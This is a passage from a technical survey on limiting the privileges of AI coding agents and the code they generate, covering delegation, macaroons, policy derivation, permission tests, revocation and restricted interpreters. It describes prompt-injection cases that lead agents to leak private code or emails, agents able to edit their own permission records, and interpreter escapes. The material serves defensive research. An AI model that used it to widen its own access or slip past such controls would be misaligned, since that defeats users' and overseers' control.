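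If an agent can change the monitor or its records, C is no longer fixed. The coding agent Amp had this flaw because it could edit its own list of approved commands. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system from Amazon for agents that write their own tools, stores each agent's grant where the agent's file tools cannot write. It also has an optional permission called `wild`, which allows shell commands outside the sandbox. An agent with `wild` could rewrite its own grant with one command, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that only a review step guards against this. Any ceiling that includes an unrestricted shell on the machine where the monitor keeps its records probably has the same problem.

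### Attenuation

Suppose the agent in the example holds permission to read, test and edit. It writes a tool that updates an outdated library, and the tool needs to edit files and fetch packages. Fetching packages is inside C, but the agent does not currently hold that permission.

Giving the tool a permission that is within C but that the agent does not yet hold would not break the non-amplification result, because no effect would leave C. But it would let the agent avoid every evidence check by writing a tool, or starting a child agent, to do what it may not yet do itself. *Attenuation*, the rule that whoever delegates authority may narrow it but never widen it, prevents this. The authority given to a tool or child agent is therefore checked against what the parent holds as well as against the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang narrow a child's authority further, to permissions that the parent holds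 and that the child's part of the task also covers.

The system could apply the clamp again and run the tool with editing alone, or refuse to run the tool. Several designs from 2026 refuse. Eisenach and colleagues make a generated tool available only if the agent's own permissions cover everything the tool declares, and they reject a child agent whose requested grant exceeds its parent's. In *AgentCap* (2026), a request that would widen authority is "malformed, not merely denied". In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent that summarises confidential contracts may send results only to the user or to internal systems. If the agent tries to create a helper that can also send results to an outside web address, the system rejects the helper before it starts work. Refusal seems better for generated code, because a tool that silently lost a permission could stop halfway through a job.

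Comparing two grants is harder than comparing two lists, because a program can recognise that one scope is narrower than another only if somebody has defined how scopes compare. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out, for example, that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". Budgets need different treatment from permissions. A parent can give the same read permission to ten children without exceeding its own grant, but if it gives each of them its whole spending limit, together they can spend ten times that limit. *AOS* therefore requires that the budgets of children running at the same time add up to no more than the parent has left.

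Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child starts. Descendants can still have access beyond the grant recorded for the first agent, because each child can also use its parent's own branches of the code repository, which that record does not list. Their theorem about all descendants therefore adds those branches to the limit at every generation. It also excludes any later grant from a person, much as Zhang and Zhang's C excludes a new grant from the user.

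### Macaroons

Attenuation is easy to enforce when one program stores all the grants, but harder when the parent, the child and the service they use are on different machines. Many systems handle this case with a technique that *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced for cloud services, long before language-model agents existed.

A *macaroon* is a pass that a program shows to a service along with a request. It carries a list of conditions, called *caveats*, and the service grants the request only if all of them hold. It also carries a code that shows nobody has removed or altered a caveat. A standard function called HMAC produces the code from a secret key and a message, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. One of the paper's examples is a storage service that holds numbered chunks of data:

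- code 1 = HMAC(service's secret key, random identifier)
- code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "chunks 100 to 500")
- code 3 = HMAC(code 2, "read only")

Each code is the key for the next, and the macaroon contains only the latest one, so whoever holds code 2 can add "read only" and calculate code 3 without contacting the service. A program that receives code 3 cannot recover code 2, so it cannot delete "read only" and still have a valid pass. It could add a more generous caveat, such as "chunks 1 to 900", but the earlier caveat would still apply. The service knows the secret key, so it can repeat the whole calculation and compare the result with the code in the macaroon.

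A caveat can also require proof from a third party, for example that a user belongs to a certain group. This would be one way to supply evidence that an agent cannot produce itself, since the proof comes from a service the agent does not control.

Macaroons have some weaknesses that matter for generated code. Anyone who holds a macaroon can use it as long as its caveats are satisfied, so giving a child program a narrowed macaroon doesn't limit it if the parent leaves the original in a file the child can read. Programs can also gain authority by collecting several macaroons. Zhang and Zhang guard against a similar problem by requiring that each action fall entirely within a single grant. Otherwise, a grant to read a secret file and another to use the network could together justify uploading the file. Finally, only a service with the secret key can check a macaroon.

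*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons to pass a request between agents. The first agent narrows the macaroon to one area of the company's data, the next narrows it further to read-only access, and neither has to contact the central server that issued it. Veski and colleagues found that each delegation was about 30 times faster than with OAuth token exchange, a standard method that requires a request to the central server every time.

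They also say that macaroons do not produce least privilege by themselves, because an agent that adds no caveats passes on all the access it has. Their main threat model assumes that the agents' ordinary code is trustworthy and only the language model's decisions are unreliable. This assumption is reasonable for a company's own agent software but not for a script the model has just written, so such a script should probably receive a macaroon that trusted software has already narrowed.

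*AgentCap* has each delegating agent sign the child's pass. When a service checks a pass, it works back through every signature to the original and confirms at each step that nobody has widened or revoked anything. It never relies on the result of an earlier check. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls macaroons the closest ancestor of his design, which gives an agent only the unexpired permissions that everyone in the line of delegation holds. Attenuation worked correctly in every trial of Tallam's prototype, but he has not yet tested a full system with live agents.

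Existing products attenuate less than these designs. According to *AuthorityLens*, a child of OpenCode's main building agent loses the ability to maintain the to-do list or start further children, but it can still edit ordinary files and run shell commands. This satisfies the rule of attenuation because the child gains no access that its parent lacked, but even a child with one small job keeps most of its parent's access.

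### Ceilings on combinations

An ordinary ceiling allows or forbids each permission separately, but some permissions are dangerous only together. For example, an owner might accept an agent that has any two of untrusted text, private data and a way to send things out, but not all three. No set C can express this rule, because C would have to contain all three permissions to allow every pair, and it would then allow all three at once.

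Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose a second kind of ceiling, a list of forbidden combinations. Their paper and Zhang and Zhang's both use the letter B, one for the most that an agent may hold and the other for the little that it holds at rest. To avoid confusion, this report uses its own letters, F and M, below.

| Meaning | Here | Zhang and Zhang | Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
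| The most an agent may hold | C | B | V ("envelope") |
| What it holds now | P | P | H |
| What it holds at rest | starting P | P₀ | B ("baseline") |
| Forbidden combinations | F | none | C ("ceiling") |
| Properties the session has picked up | M | none | Π |

Each permission can have any of the properties U (untrusted input), S (sensitive data) and X (an external channel, or the power to change something outside). When an agent receives a permission, the system adds its properties to M. The system refuses any request that would complete a forbidden combination, such as U, S and X together.

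Nothing leaves M during a session. If the agent reads a private file and then gives up the permission, S stays in M, because the model may still have the contents in its context. Child agents share their parent's M. The session ends only when the system discards the agent's context, and the agent cannot clear M by starting a new session.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated attack, using numbers they chose to make the behaviour visible. At minute 90, an agent begins summarising issues in a public code repository and reads a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92, it gains read access to one private repository a minute. At minute 96, it asks to open a pull request on the public repository, and the system refuses because this would add X to a session that already has U and S. By minute 111, the agent has lost access to all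 the private repositories. It tries again at minute 125, but the system still refuses because S is still in M. An ordinary ceiling that permitted both reading private code and opening pull requests would have allowed the attack.

The agent lost its access to the private repositories because extra authority in this design also draws on a budget that refills slowly. Broader permissions, repeated requests and sessions close to a forbidden combination use up the budget faster. The budget limits how much extra authority an agent can hold and for how long, but only loosely. With the simulation's settings and no extra credit from the owner, it would allow up to 900 repository-minutes of basic read access in an hour, before any extra deductions, and copying a repository can take seconds. The list of forbidden combinations provides most of the protection here.

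It also obstructs legitimate work. Once the agent has read a public issue, somebody who wants to move private code into a public project needs either the owner to approve an exception or a trusted process to clean the data and pass it to a separate session. The scheme depends on correct labels. If somebody labels a tool that has an external channel as having none, the system will approve the combination it is meant to prevent. Parkinson and colleagues list reliable labelling as an open question, and they have not yet built or tested the system. Tallam proposes a similar rule, under which an agent that has read confidential material may lose the right to send anything outside for the rest of the session.

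### Information flow and the user's intent

Neither kind of ceiling fully controls where data goes, because an agent can still leak a secret by combining a permitted read with a permitted write. Zhang and Zhang exclude information flow from their theorem. A combination ceiling blocks some of these leaks, but only by treating everything the agent sends as if it might contain everything the agent has read. It also cannot track data that reaches an unrelated agent, for example through a shared file.

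Eisenach and colleagues describe a way to limit the flow of information itself, using two agents. The first can read private source code but has no network access, and the second can reach research websites but has none of the code. The first agent sends the second a question of fixed length. If the question is k bytes long, the second agent can reveal at most 8k bits about the code, however much it sends out. This holds only if no other information passes from the first agent to the second, including through the timing or number of messages. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit, and even a small limit may be unsafe, because 32 bytes can hold a modern encryption key.

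A ceiling also does not check whether a permitted action is what the user wanted, so it would not stop the signing-key attack. Zhang and Zhang allow for a separate check, in which someone or something judges from an action's meaning whether it serves the user's goal. Their proof does not use this check, so the ceiling still holds if the judgment is wrong, though it cannot correct the mistake.

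## Choosing the ceiling before the code is written

How well a fixed ceiling works depends on the decision that set it. For the failing-test job, a person or system must decide in advance that the agent's code needs the project and the test runner but not the network. The common ways of deciding differ mainly in what information they use and who could have tampered with it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who could corrupt it |
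|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profile | A vendor's or organisation's idea of typical work | The same limits for every task | Whoever maintains the profile |
| Written policy | A person's knowledge of the task | Rules for one task or kind of task | The writer, mostly by mistake |
| Derived policy | The user's request and a list of tools | Rules for this request, written by a model | Anyone whose text the model reads first |
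| Mined policy | Records of earlier runs | Permission for whatever those runs used | Anyone who can influence the code or data in those runs |

### Fixed profiles

Docker, a widely used program for running containers, applies a default profile that has to suit almost any software. According to *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017), the profile allowed more than 300 system calls, while the eight containers in the study each used 66 to 105 during testing.

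A profile fixed long before a task has the advantage that an instruction planted in the task cannot change it, but it also takes no account of what the task needs. Santos-Grueiro measured this in 17 coding scenarios, each with a written scope and with tempting but irrelevant resources within the agent's reach. Each scenario ran five times. With full access, the agent went outside the scope in every run. A fixed list of allowed tools and paths reduced this only to 82% of runs, and a general-purpose sandbox to 86%. Even reading an irrelevant notes file could count as a violation, so these figures are not rates of serious harm, but they do show that a general profile does little to limit an agent's access to what one task needs.

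Network rules have the same limitation. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that a coarse rule can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved server but not from sending too much data to an approved one. A fixed profile is probably most useful as an outer limit that blocks actions no ordinary coding task needs, such as loading kernel code.

### Written policies

A person who knows the task can set a much more precise ceiling. Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, takes a written *contract* for each task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what else it may request, which events end that extra access, and what is always forbidden. Text the agent reads later cannot change the contract.

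Predicting what the work will involve is difficult. In 37 coding tasks, many of which needed a neighbouring file or another extra resource, an agent limited to its starting list succeeded only 21% of the time. When it could also request the extras declared in the contract, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 97% under the fixed list of tools and paths. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one for the same task.

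An overly generous policy is harder to notice than an overly strict one. As *AgentKernel* points out, a system cannot detect the excess by checking actions against the policy, because the policy is the standard for the check. In the AgentKernel design, each stage of a delegation carries a signed limit, and a policy can deny actions within that limit but never grant anything beyond it. This contains mistakes at later stages, but an overly generous first limit would still go undetected.

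Writing a contract may be worthwhile for a job that runs every night, but developers are unlikely to write one for every request they type into a coding agent.

### Policies derived from the request

A model can write the policy instead. The best-developed example is *Progent* (Tianneng Shi, Jingxuan He and colleagues, 2025). Before the agent starts work, a language model receives the user's request and a list of the available tools, and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The model hasn't read any web pages, emails or files yet, so an attacker could have influenced it only through the request itself.

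In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and sending the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent therefore needs more tools, but that need comes from text an attacker could have written. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

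Progent handles such changes in three steps:

1. A model decides whether the policy may need an update. It sees the request and the agent's latest action, but not the result of that action.
2. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares the two policies. If every call that the new policy allows was already allowed, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

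The planted text might lead the model to propose permission to send email, but it cannot make the solver classify that proposal as a narrowing. Tianneng Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*: the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

They tested several arrangements on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions:

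| Arrangement | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the initial policy. Approving every expansion was still safer than never updating the policy. Only 6% of the updates were expansions; the rest left the policy no wider, and many probably made it tighter. In the example, once the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the policy allows messages only to `alice`.

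On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools the task needed. Rules written by hand, with knowledge of which tools to trust, reduced the rate to 0%. The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so policies may prevent fewer attacks as models improve.

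These results do not transfer directly to generated code, because Progent checks calls to tools, and a single call to a Python interpreter can contain an entire program. For code, the derived rules have to become limits the operating system can enforce.

Progent also lets an organisation write *generic policies* that stay fixed across all tasks. Under the paper's algorithm, a task's own policy decides any call that the generic policy neither allows nor forbids, so only the explicit prohibitions act as a fixed ceiling. The task policy can therefore allow a dangerous tool that nobody thought to forbid, although the paper claims that adding a task policy can never allow more than the generic policy does.

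### Updating a policy after the agent has read untrusted text

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text in a tool's output could make Progent's update mechanism loosen its restrictions. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but the user or an automatic rule must still decide whether an expansion is legitimate. As an alternative, Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's context and deriving a policy from scratch, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned.

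In *Pincer* (2026), a separate model votes twice on each request for access. The first vote uses only trusted information and a cleaned-up version of the request. The second also uses the contents of the requested file, the agent's reason for the request and the agent's earlier requests. The agent gets access only if both votes are in favour, so untrusted text can cause a refusal but cannot overturn one.

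This allows rules such as "only open files that contain no secrets", which require looking inside the file. A planted sentence might still lead the second vote to approve a file that contains secrets. Only the first vote then offers protection, which is no worse than having no second vote.

In *ActPlane* (2026), any rule that the system loads before the agent starts, whether a person or a model wrote it, outranks every later rule. The agent can add its own rules as it works, but cannot use them to weaken the earlier ones. This is close to a generation-time ceiling, and it lets a system use model-written policies without trusting the model for the whole task.

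Setting a policy before the code is written protects it from tampering, but the policy may still not match what the user meant. For example, "Fix the failing test" does not specify whether the agent may upgrade a library, so a model has to guess. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that systems that enforce formal policies give strong guarantees only if the policy is correct, and treats reliably checking a policy against a request in ordinary language as an unsolved problem.

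### Policies mined from observed runs

Another approach is to watch what a program uses and forbid everything else. Jamrozik, von Styp-Rekowsky and Zeller introduced this technique, *sandbox mining*, in *Mining Sandboxes* (2016). Their prototype, BoxMate, automatically explores an Android app and records the sensitive resources it uses. The resulting sandbox blocks access to any other sensitive resource or asks the user whether to allow it. This catches malicious code that stays dormant during the exploration and later tries to use a new sensitive resource.

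Jamrozik (2018), in a thesis also called *Mining Sandboxes*, describes how this worked for Snapchat. BoxMate monitored calls to 97 sensitive Android functions and found 11 distinct calls within ten minutes. One call, which read the phone numbers in the user's contacts, first appeared when the button for finding friends was pressed during exploration. A stricter version of the policy ties each call to the button that triggered it, so code running in the background could not read the contacts. Mining took less than an hour per app, and frequently used features needed few or no user confirmations.

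The technique also works on Linux. In *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, automatic tests stopped finding new system calls in less than two minutes. The mined policies caused no false alarms in use cases that covered the containers' core functions, and they slowed the containers by 0.6% to 2.14%. These use cases provide little evidence about rarely used functions, which are more likely to cause false alarms.

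Mining detected malware less reliably in a larger study, *Scaling Up* (Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which examined Android apps that someone had copied, altered and republished. The method labelled a copy as malware if, during automatic testing, it made any sensitive calls that the original did not. On 102 pairs of apps from earlier research, the method had an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines missed malware and false alarms, and 1 is the best possible score), but on 4,076 pairs it scored 0.54. It missed 1,170 of the 1,337 samples from one family of advertising malware.

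A miss means that the altered app made no new sensitive calls during the test. A mined sandbox might still block the harmful code later if it was dormant, but would let it through if it used only functions that the original app also used. The study therefore measures how well mining detects malware rather than how well it confines programs. It still suggests that a benign program's permissions allow a good deal of unwanted behaviour.

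Generated code poses a further problem because mining depends on the observed runs being clean. A newly generated script has no clean history, and observing the script itself would add any malicious calls to the policy. It is better to observe the stable parts of the job. In the failing-test case, an organisation could run the test suite on the last version of the project that a person reviewed, record the access it used, and apply those limits to the agent's new script.

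### Aletheia's test for unnecessary permissions

None of these methods directly shows whether a task needs a particular permission. *Aletheia* (Jieke Shi, Yuchen Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing the permission and running the task again. It studies *rule files*, such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. A rule file can contain a legitimate instruction to run a build tool, but an attacker who can edit the file can add a request for access that the developer's task does not need.

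In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total` without changing what it does. The rule file adds an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. An agent could do both, and the finished code would pass every test and contain no trace of the upload.

Aletheia examines the rule file as follows:

1. A language model translates the rule file's requests into typed permissions, each of which pairs an action with a resource. The upload becomes three permissions, for reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server. Further checks look for badly formed permissions, permissions that the rule file does not support, and requests that the model missed.
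2. Aletheia builds a sandbox with all three permissions, plus a baseline that the task needs anyway, such as editing the source file. The baseline comes from the task and not from the rule file, so an attacker cannot enlarge it by calling the upload a requirement.
3. It builds three more sandboxes, each without one of the permissions.
4. The agent performs the same task in every sandbox, starting each time from a fresh copy of the project. The rule file still contains the upload instruction, so only the agent's access changes.
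5. The same functional tests check each result. They confirm that the new name works, that the old one is gone, and that the function gives the right answers for empty, ordinary and discounted orders.

If the agent completes the rename without access to the server, the rename did not need the server. More exactly, Aletheia calls a permission p unnecessary when three conditions hold:

Pass(full) and Pass(without p) and Access(without p) ⊊ Access(full)

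The symbol ⊊ means that the first set is strictly smaller than the second. This condition matters because permissions overlap. Suppose the rule file also asked to read the whole project folder, which contains the archive. Removing the separate permission to read the archive would then change nothing, and a successful run would be no evidence that the agent could work without reading the archive.

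Aletheia flags the rule file as suspicious if it requests even one unnecessary permission. Checking a file that requests n permissions takes n + 1 runs, because all the comparisons share one full run. The full run permits the upload, so anyone using the method would want to use stand-in files and servers.

Jieke Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 malicious rule files and 85 benign ones, 80 of which came from real projects. It flagged all the malicious files and 3 of the benign ones, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Testing a benign file took 44.35 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. These averages exclude malicious files, which could take longer and cost more if they request more permissions.

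Every test used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function needs almost no access beyond the baseline, so nearly any extra access a malicious file requests is unnecessary. A much simpler check that flagged every file requesting anything beyond the baseline might have done almost as well, but the paper does not compare Aletheia with one. A harder test would use tasks that need the network or a credential, with an attack that misuses the same kind of access.

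### What a passing test cannot show

A passing test shows that the agent could complete one task, as the tests define it, without the access that Aletheia removed. It does not cover any real requirement that the tests leave out. An unnecessary permission is also not proof of an attack, because a permission that is useless for a rename may be essential for publishing a release.

Testing each permission separately also doesn't show which ones can be removed together. Suppose a rule file requests two editing tools, either of which can perform the rename. The task succeeds if either tool is removed, but may fail if both are. Aletheia therefore does not find the smallest set of permissions for a task. A user could find a small set by removing permissions one after another and restoring any that the task fails without, although the result might depend on the order.

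A failed run is even less informative, because the agent may have planned poorly or run out of time for reasons unrelated to the missing permission. A permission the task needs can still be dangerous. The signing-key attack used the permission to edit source files, which no test of this kind would remove.

### Install, test, deploy

A task may need a permission for only a small part of its work. Repairing a program, for example, might involve installing a missing package, running the tests and deploying the result. Installation needs the network, testing often does not, and deployment needs a credential that no test should be able to use. A single ceiling for the whole job has to include all of this access, and if it all stays active throughout, a script that runs during testing can use the deployment credential.

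Santos-Grueiro calls access that outlasts its purpose *lingering authority*. PORTICO removes it by issuing temporary permissions and cancelling them when a specified event occurs. In the paper's example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file, `src/api.py`, and carry it through to another, `src/serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the test command.
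2. It requests the second file. The contract lists this file as an allowed extra, so PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and editing it. A handle is a reference to one resource and one kind of action, and PORTICO checks it against its own record of current grants before each use.
3. The agent edits the second file.
4. The relevant tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handles.
5. The agent tries to use an old handle, and PORTICO refuses.

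PORTICO runs the tests itself and ignores the agent's claims that they passed or that the work is finished. The contract declares every possible extra permission in advance, so temporary access can begin and end without raising the overall limit.

The main comparison was between PORTICO and an otherwise identical system that never cancelled permissions. Both completed the task in all 10 runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts and the other system allowed all 10. In six further cases, a live model was told to reuse old access to write a file, alter the version history or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other system allowed them. The design nearly guaranteed these results, since the second system could not cancel permissions. They confirm that revocation worked, but they do not measure how often an attacker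 would exploit old access in practice.

In separate tests on real Python projects, agents completed all 42 trials without revocation but only 31 of 42 with it. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to renew it, and some models did not request it again.

If access ends only when the tests pass, a hijacked agent can keep its access by leaving a test broken. PORTICO also accepts the end of a phase as a closing event, which is harder for the agent to delay when something else controls the phases. PORTICO covers only actions that go through its monitor, so generated code needs another precaution. A background process that a script started during installation could keep a network connection open into the testing phase. Stopping everything in the old sandbox and then starting the next phase in a new one would prevent this.

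### Approval habits and the cost of a wrong ceiling

When a ceiling is too low, work stops, as it did in four-fifths of the runs in which PORTICO's agent could not request more access. Most developers would probably approve whatever the agent asked for, or turn the limits off, rather than tolerate that for long.

Overly broad permission requests, as well as frequent ones, can teach people to approve everything. Jamrozik argues this about Android's permission groups. At the time, an app that needed a few of the user's contacts had to request the right to read, change and delete all of them. Refusing might make the app useless, so users had a reason to accept. Jamrozik offers this as a possible but unmeasured explanation of users' habits. The argument suggests that a coding agent should ask to "connect to this package server during installation" instead of asking for "network access".

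For choosing a ceiling, it would be more useful to know how often people approve requests they should refuse than to know the 93% approval rate that one vendor reported. A company could measure this by occasionally inserting a fake request, much as some companies send staff fake phishing emails.

In Progent's tests, approving every expansion let 1.0% of attacks succeed, compared with none under careful review. The gap is small partly because the initial policy had already stopped most of the attacks. Tianneng Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who approves the wrong expansion, or gives an ambiguous request, can still leave the agent with more access than it needs. But users have fewer requests to review because only expansions need their approval. If a job produced 50 policy updates and 6% of them were expansions, the user would see three requests.

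The harm done by each kind of error also depends on the permission. Letting a program read an extra file in a disposable copy of a project usually does little harm, so a ceiling can be fairly generous there and spare the user many interruptions. With a deployment credential, a wrongful refusal might delay the work by a few minutes, while a wrongful approval could lead to the loss of the production database. Narrow grants, early revocation and requests for approval therefore make most sense for credentials, network access and deployment.

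## Restricting what a generated program can express

The operating system can enforce a privilege ceiling on any program, as the next section describes, but a programming language can also enforce one by limiting the operations it offers. If a shop manager asks an agent how many orders are more than a week late, the agent might write a few lines of Python that read the orders, compare dates and print a number. Ordinary Python can also delete files, start other programs and open network connections. If the code runs in a version of Python that lacks those operations, they don't have to be blocked later.

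### Asking the model for less privilege

The easiest method is to instruct the model to limit its own privileges. In their tests of tool choice, Yang and colleagues added security rules to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The rules told the model to prefer tools with fewer privileges, to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. This reduced the needless use of powerful tools by three small Qwen models, but the reduction was smaller once the lower-privilege tools began to fail.

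Training worked better. The researchers showed the models worked examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded them most for finishing a job with low-privilege tools. Qwen3-8B's rate of taking more access than it needed fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a smaller model built for longer reasoning got down to 18.9%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Even the lower rate, measured with nobody attacking the model, is still far too high for training to serve as a privilege ceiling.

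Ordinary safety training does not seem to teach models to avoid needlessly powerful tools when doing harmless tasks. AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests, cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's needless use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

These figures describe choices between tools, not the access that generated code uses. The closest evidence for code comes from Firouzi and colleagues, who found that most server scripts were still insecure when the request explicitly asked for security.

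### Scanning for forbidden calls

A scanner checks a program before it runs and rejects it if it contains a forbidden operation, such as a call that deletes files. This works when the operation appears openly in the program's text, but a program in a general-purpose language like Python can often perform the operation without writing it openly.

One reason a scanner can miss a forbidden function is that a program can build code while it runs. Python can look up a function from a name stored as text, and it can execute text as code. If the program assembles that text from pieces, the forbidden name never appears in the source. A scanner could ban every feature that makes this possible, but legitimate programs use some of them too.

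Trusted libraries cause a different problem, as in the PandasAI case. A program that mentions only an approved data library can often reach whatever that library has loaded, including functions that run system commands. Approved functions can also have side effects. For example, a function that saves a table has to write a file. PandasAI's maintainers later added a language model to judge whether code was safe, but NVIDIA considers that check open to bypass too. The maintainers also released an extension that runs the code in a container.

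Scanning is still worth doing, because a lot of bad code is careless rather than disguised. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that looks for text patterns and suspicious code structures, stopped 68% of the unsafe programs in a test described below and let through 93% of the safe ones, without running any of them. A scan can also save a developer from investigating a program that would have failed in the sandbox anyway.

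### Interpreters with a list of permitted imports

An interpreter is the software that runs code in a language such as Python. A restricted interpreter refuses anything not on its list of what is allowed, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. One of the best known is part of smolagents, a Hugging Face library for agents that act by writing Python. This interpreter works through the program one operation at a time, rejects operations it has no rule for, and stops programs that run too long. It also limits *imports*, the statements that load libraries. The default list of allowed imports has 11 modules for jobs such as arithmetic, dates and text matching, according to Williams in *Autonomous AI Agents*.

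The interpreter has had its own flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) records an escape from version 1.14.0 in which a program used permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code, despite checks before and during execution. Hugging Face now describes the interpreter more cautiously. An older version of its *Secure code execution* presented the interpreter as designed for security, though "not watertight". Its *Python code executors* now states that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and recommends a remote sandbox for untrusted code.

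Developers can also weaken the list by adding libraries to save time. Williams found that a lesson in Hugging Face's own course on agents, which had more than 100,000 sign-ups, added `pandas`, `numpy` and `json` without warning that these common data-handling libraries can also read or write files. In Williams's tests, a model restricted to those libraries could read and write files on the machine, though not reliably. Those files might include the agent's own source code, which a hijacked agent could rewrite so that its instructions later run outside the restricted interpreter.

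Similar mistakes have turned up elsewhere:

- If a developer permits `requests`, the usual Python library for web access, smolagents does not check which addresses the code contacts, according to Miggo's *CVE-2026-2654*.
- Agenta, a platform for building and testing AI applications, ran its users' code in a restricted form of Python but listed `numpy` as safe. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026) rates the resulting escape 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

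Adding a library to the import list gives the program everything the library can do, along with much of what it loads, when the developer usually wanted one or two functions. Williams recommends writing a narrow tool instead. For the late orders, that could be a single function that returns the order list. A person can review one short function in a few minutes, which isn't possible with `numpy`.

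### STELP: translating code into a safe subset

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, restrict the grammar of the language as well as its libraries. STELP, developed at the bank Capital One, is a *transpiler*, a program that translates source code into other source code. In this case it turns Python into Python with extra checks:

1. STELP parses the program into a *syntax tree*, which represents its structure. The statement `x = 1 + 3`, for example, becomes an assignment with a variable on one side and an addition on the other.
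2. It compares the tree with a configuration that lists the permitted parts of Python, and rejects a program that uses anything else.
3. It walks through the tree, translating and running one statement at a time while it keeps track of the variables. When it reaches a function call, it checks that the function is on the permitted list.
4. It sends calls to outside tools through a separate proxy service, with time limits and automatic retries.
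5. If it blocks something, a language model turns the error into advice, and the generator tries again.

The configuration is therefore the ceiling, and an organisation can set it to suit the job. For the safety test, Shinde and colleagues used this one:

| Part of the program | What the configuration accepts |
|---|---|
| Grammar | Functions, assignments, conditions, loops, error handling, imports and ordinary expressions |
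| Built-in functions | About 25, such as `len` and `sorted`, but not `open`, which opens files |
| Libraries | `collections`, `copy`, `hashlib`, `math`, `random`, `re`, `string` and `typing` |
| Explicit prohibitions | `exec` and `eval`, which run text as code, and loops that begin `while True` |
| Limits | 100,000 loop iterations, 5 levels of nested loops, a stack depth of 20 and 200 milliseconds |

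The correctness test used 361 programs with known outputs from a public collection, chosen because they fitted the configuration. STELP produced the right output for all of them. This shows that the translation is faithful within the subset, but not how much ordinary Python falls outside it.

The safety test used 634 short programs, of which 164 were the standard solutions to HumanEval, a set of simple programming exercises. A language model made the other 470 by inserting a flaw into these solutions, such as an endless loop or an attempt to open a system file, and people then checked them. STELP blocked all 470 and allowed 98.1% of the safe programs, refusing about three.

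These are good numbers, but the test favored STELP. Shinde and colleagues wrote the configuration by hand to contain only what the safe programs needed, then adjusted it slightly, and did not try it afterwards on a separate set of programs. The comparison with CodeShield is also uneven, because CodeShield was not tailored to the test. By the researchers' account, it supports only two of the benchmark's twelve kinds of flaw, and most of the others concern matters like deadlocks and runaway loops. None of the flawed programs came from an attacker trying to get past STELP.

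The reasons for the blocks are more informative than the total:

| Reason for stopping the program | Programs |
|---|---|
| Function not on the list | 311 |
| Loop beginning `while True` | 70 |
| Import not on the list | 22 |
| Time, stack or loop-depth limit | 32 |
| Grammar not on the list | 5 |
| Ordinary error, such as division by zero | 30 |

Lists of permitted functions, imports and grammar did most of the blocking, which is encouraging because such lists are easy to write and check. The 30 ordinary errors are harder to credit to STELP, since some of those programs would probably have crashed in plain Python too. The ban on `while True` would be a nuisance in practice, because many harmless programs start a loop that way and exit it when they have finished.

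The slowdown was small for most programs. Across 262 of the correctness samples, the median slowdown was 0.19 milliseconds and the mean was 4.93, but the worst was 520. Loops slow down the most because the checks repeat on every pass. The worst case would have exceeded the safety configuration's 200-millisecond limit, so the timing test presumably used a looser limit. Even half a second may not matter much compared with the time taken by a call to a language model or a remote database.

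Because STELP runs a program statement by statement, a blocked program can leave a job half done, a drawback that the figures do not measure. In one of the paper's examples, a program searches an encyclopedia, adds something to a database and then tries to open a network connection, which is forbidden. STELP stops it at that line, after the earlier lines have run.

The feedback step helped a model repair 90.2% of the programs in fewer than two retries, but explaining exactly which rule a program broke would also help a hijacked generator look for a gap in the configuration.

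### Programs that hold only what they were given

Instead of listing what a program may call, a runtime can start it with nothing and hand it the few objects it needs. The program for the late orders might look like this:

```python
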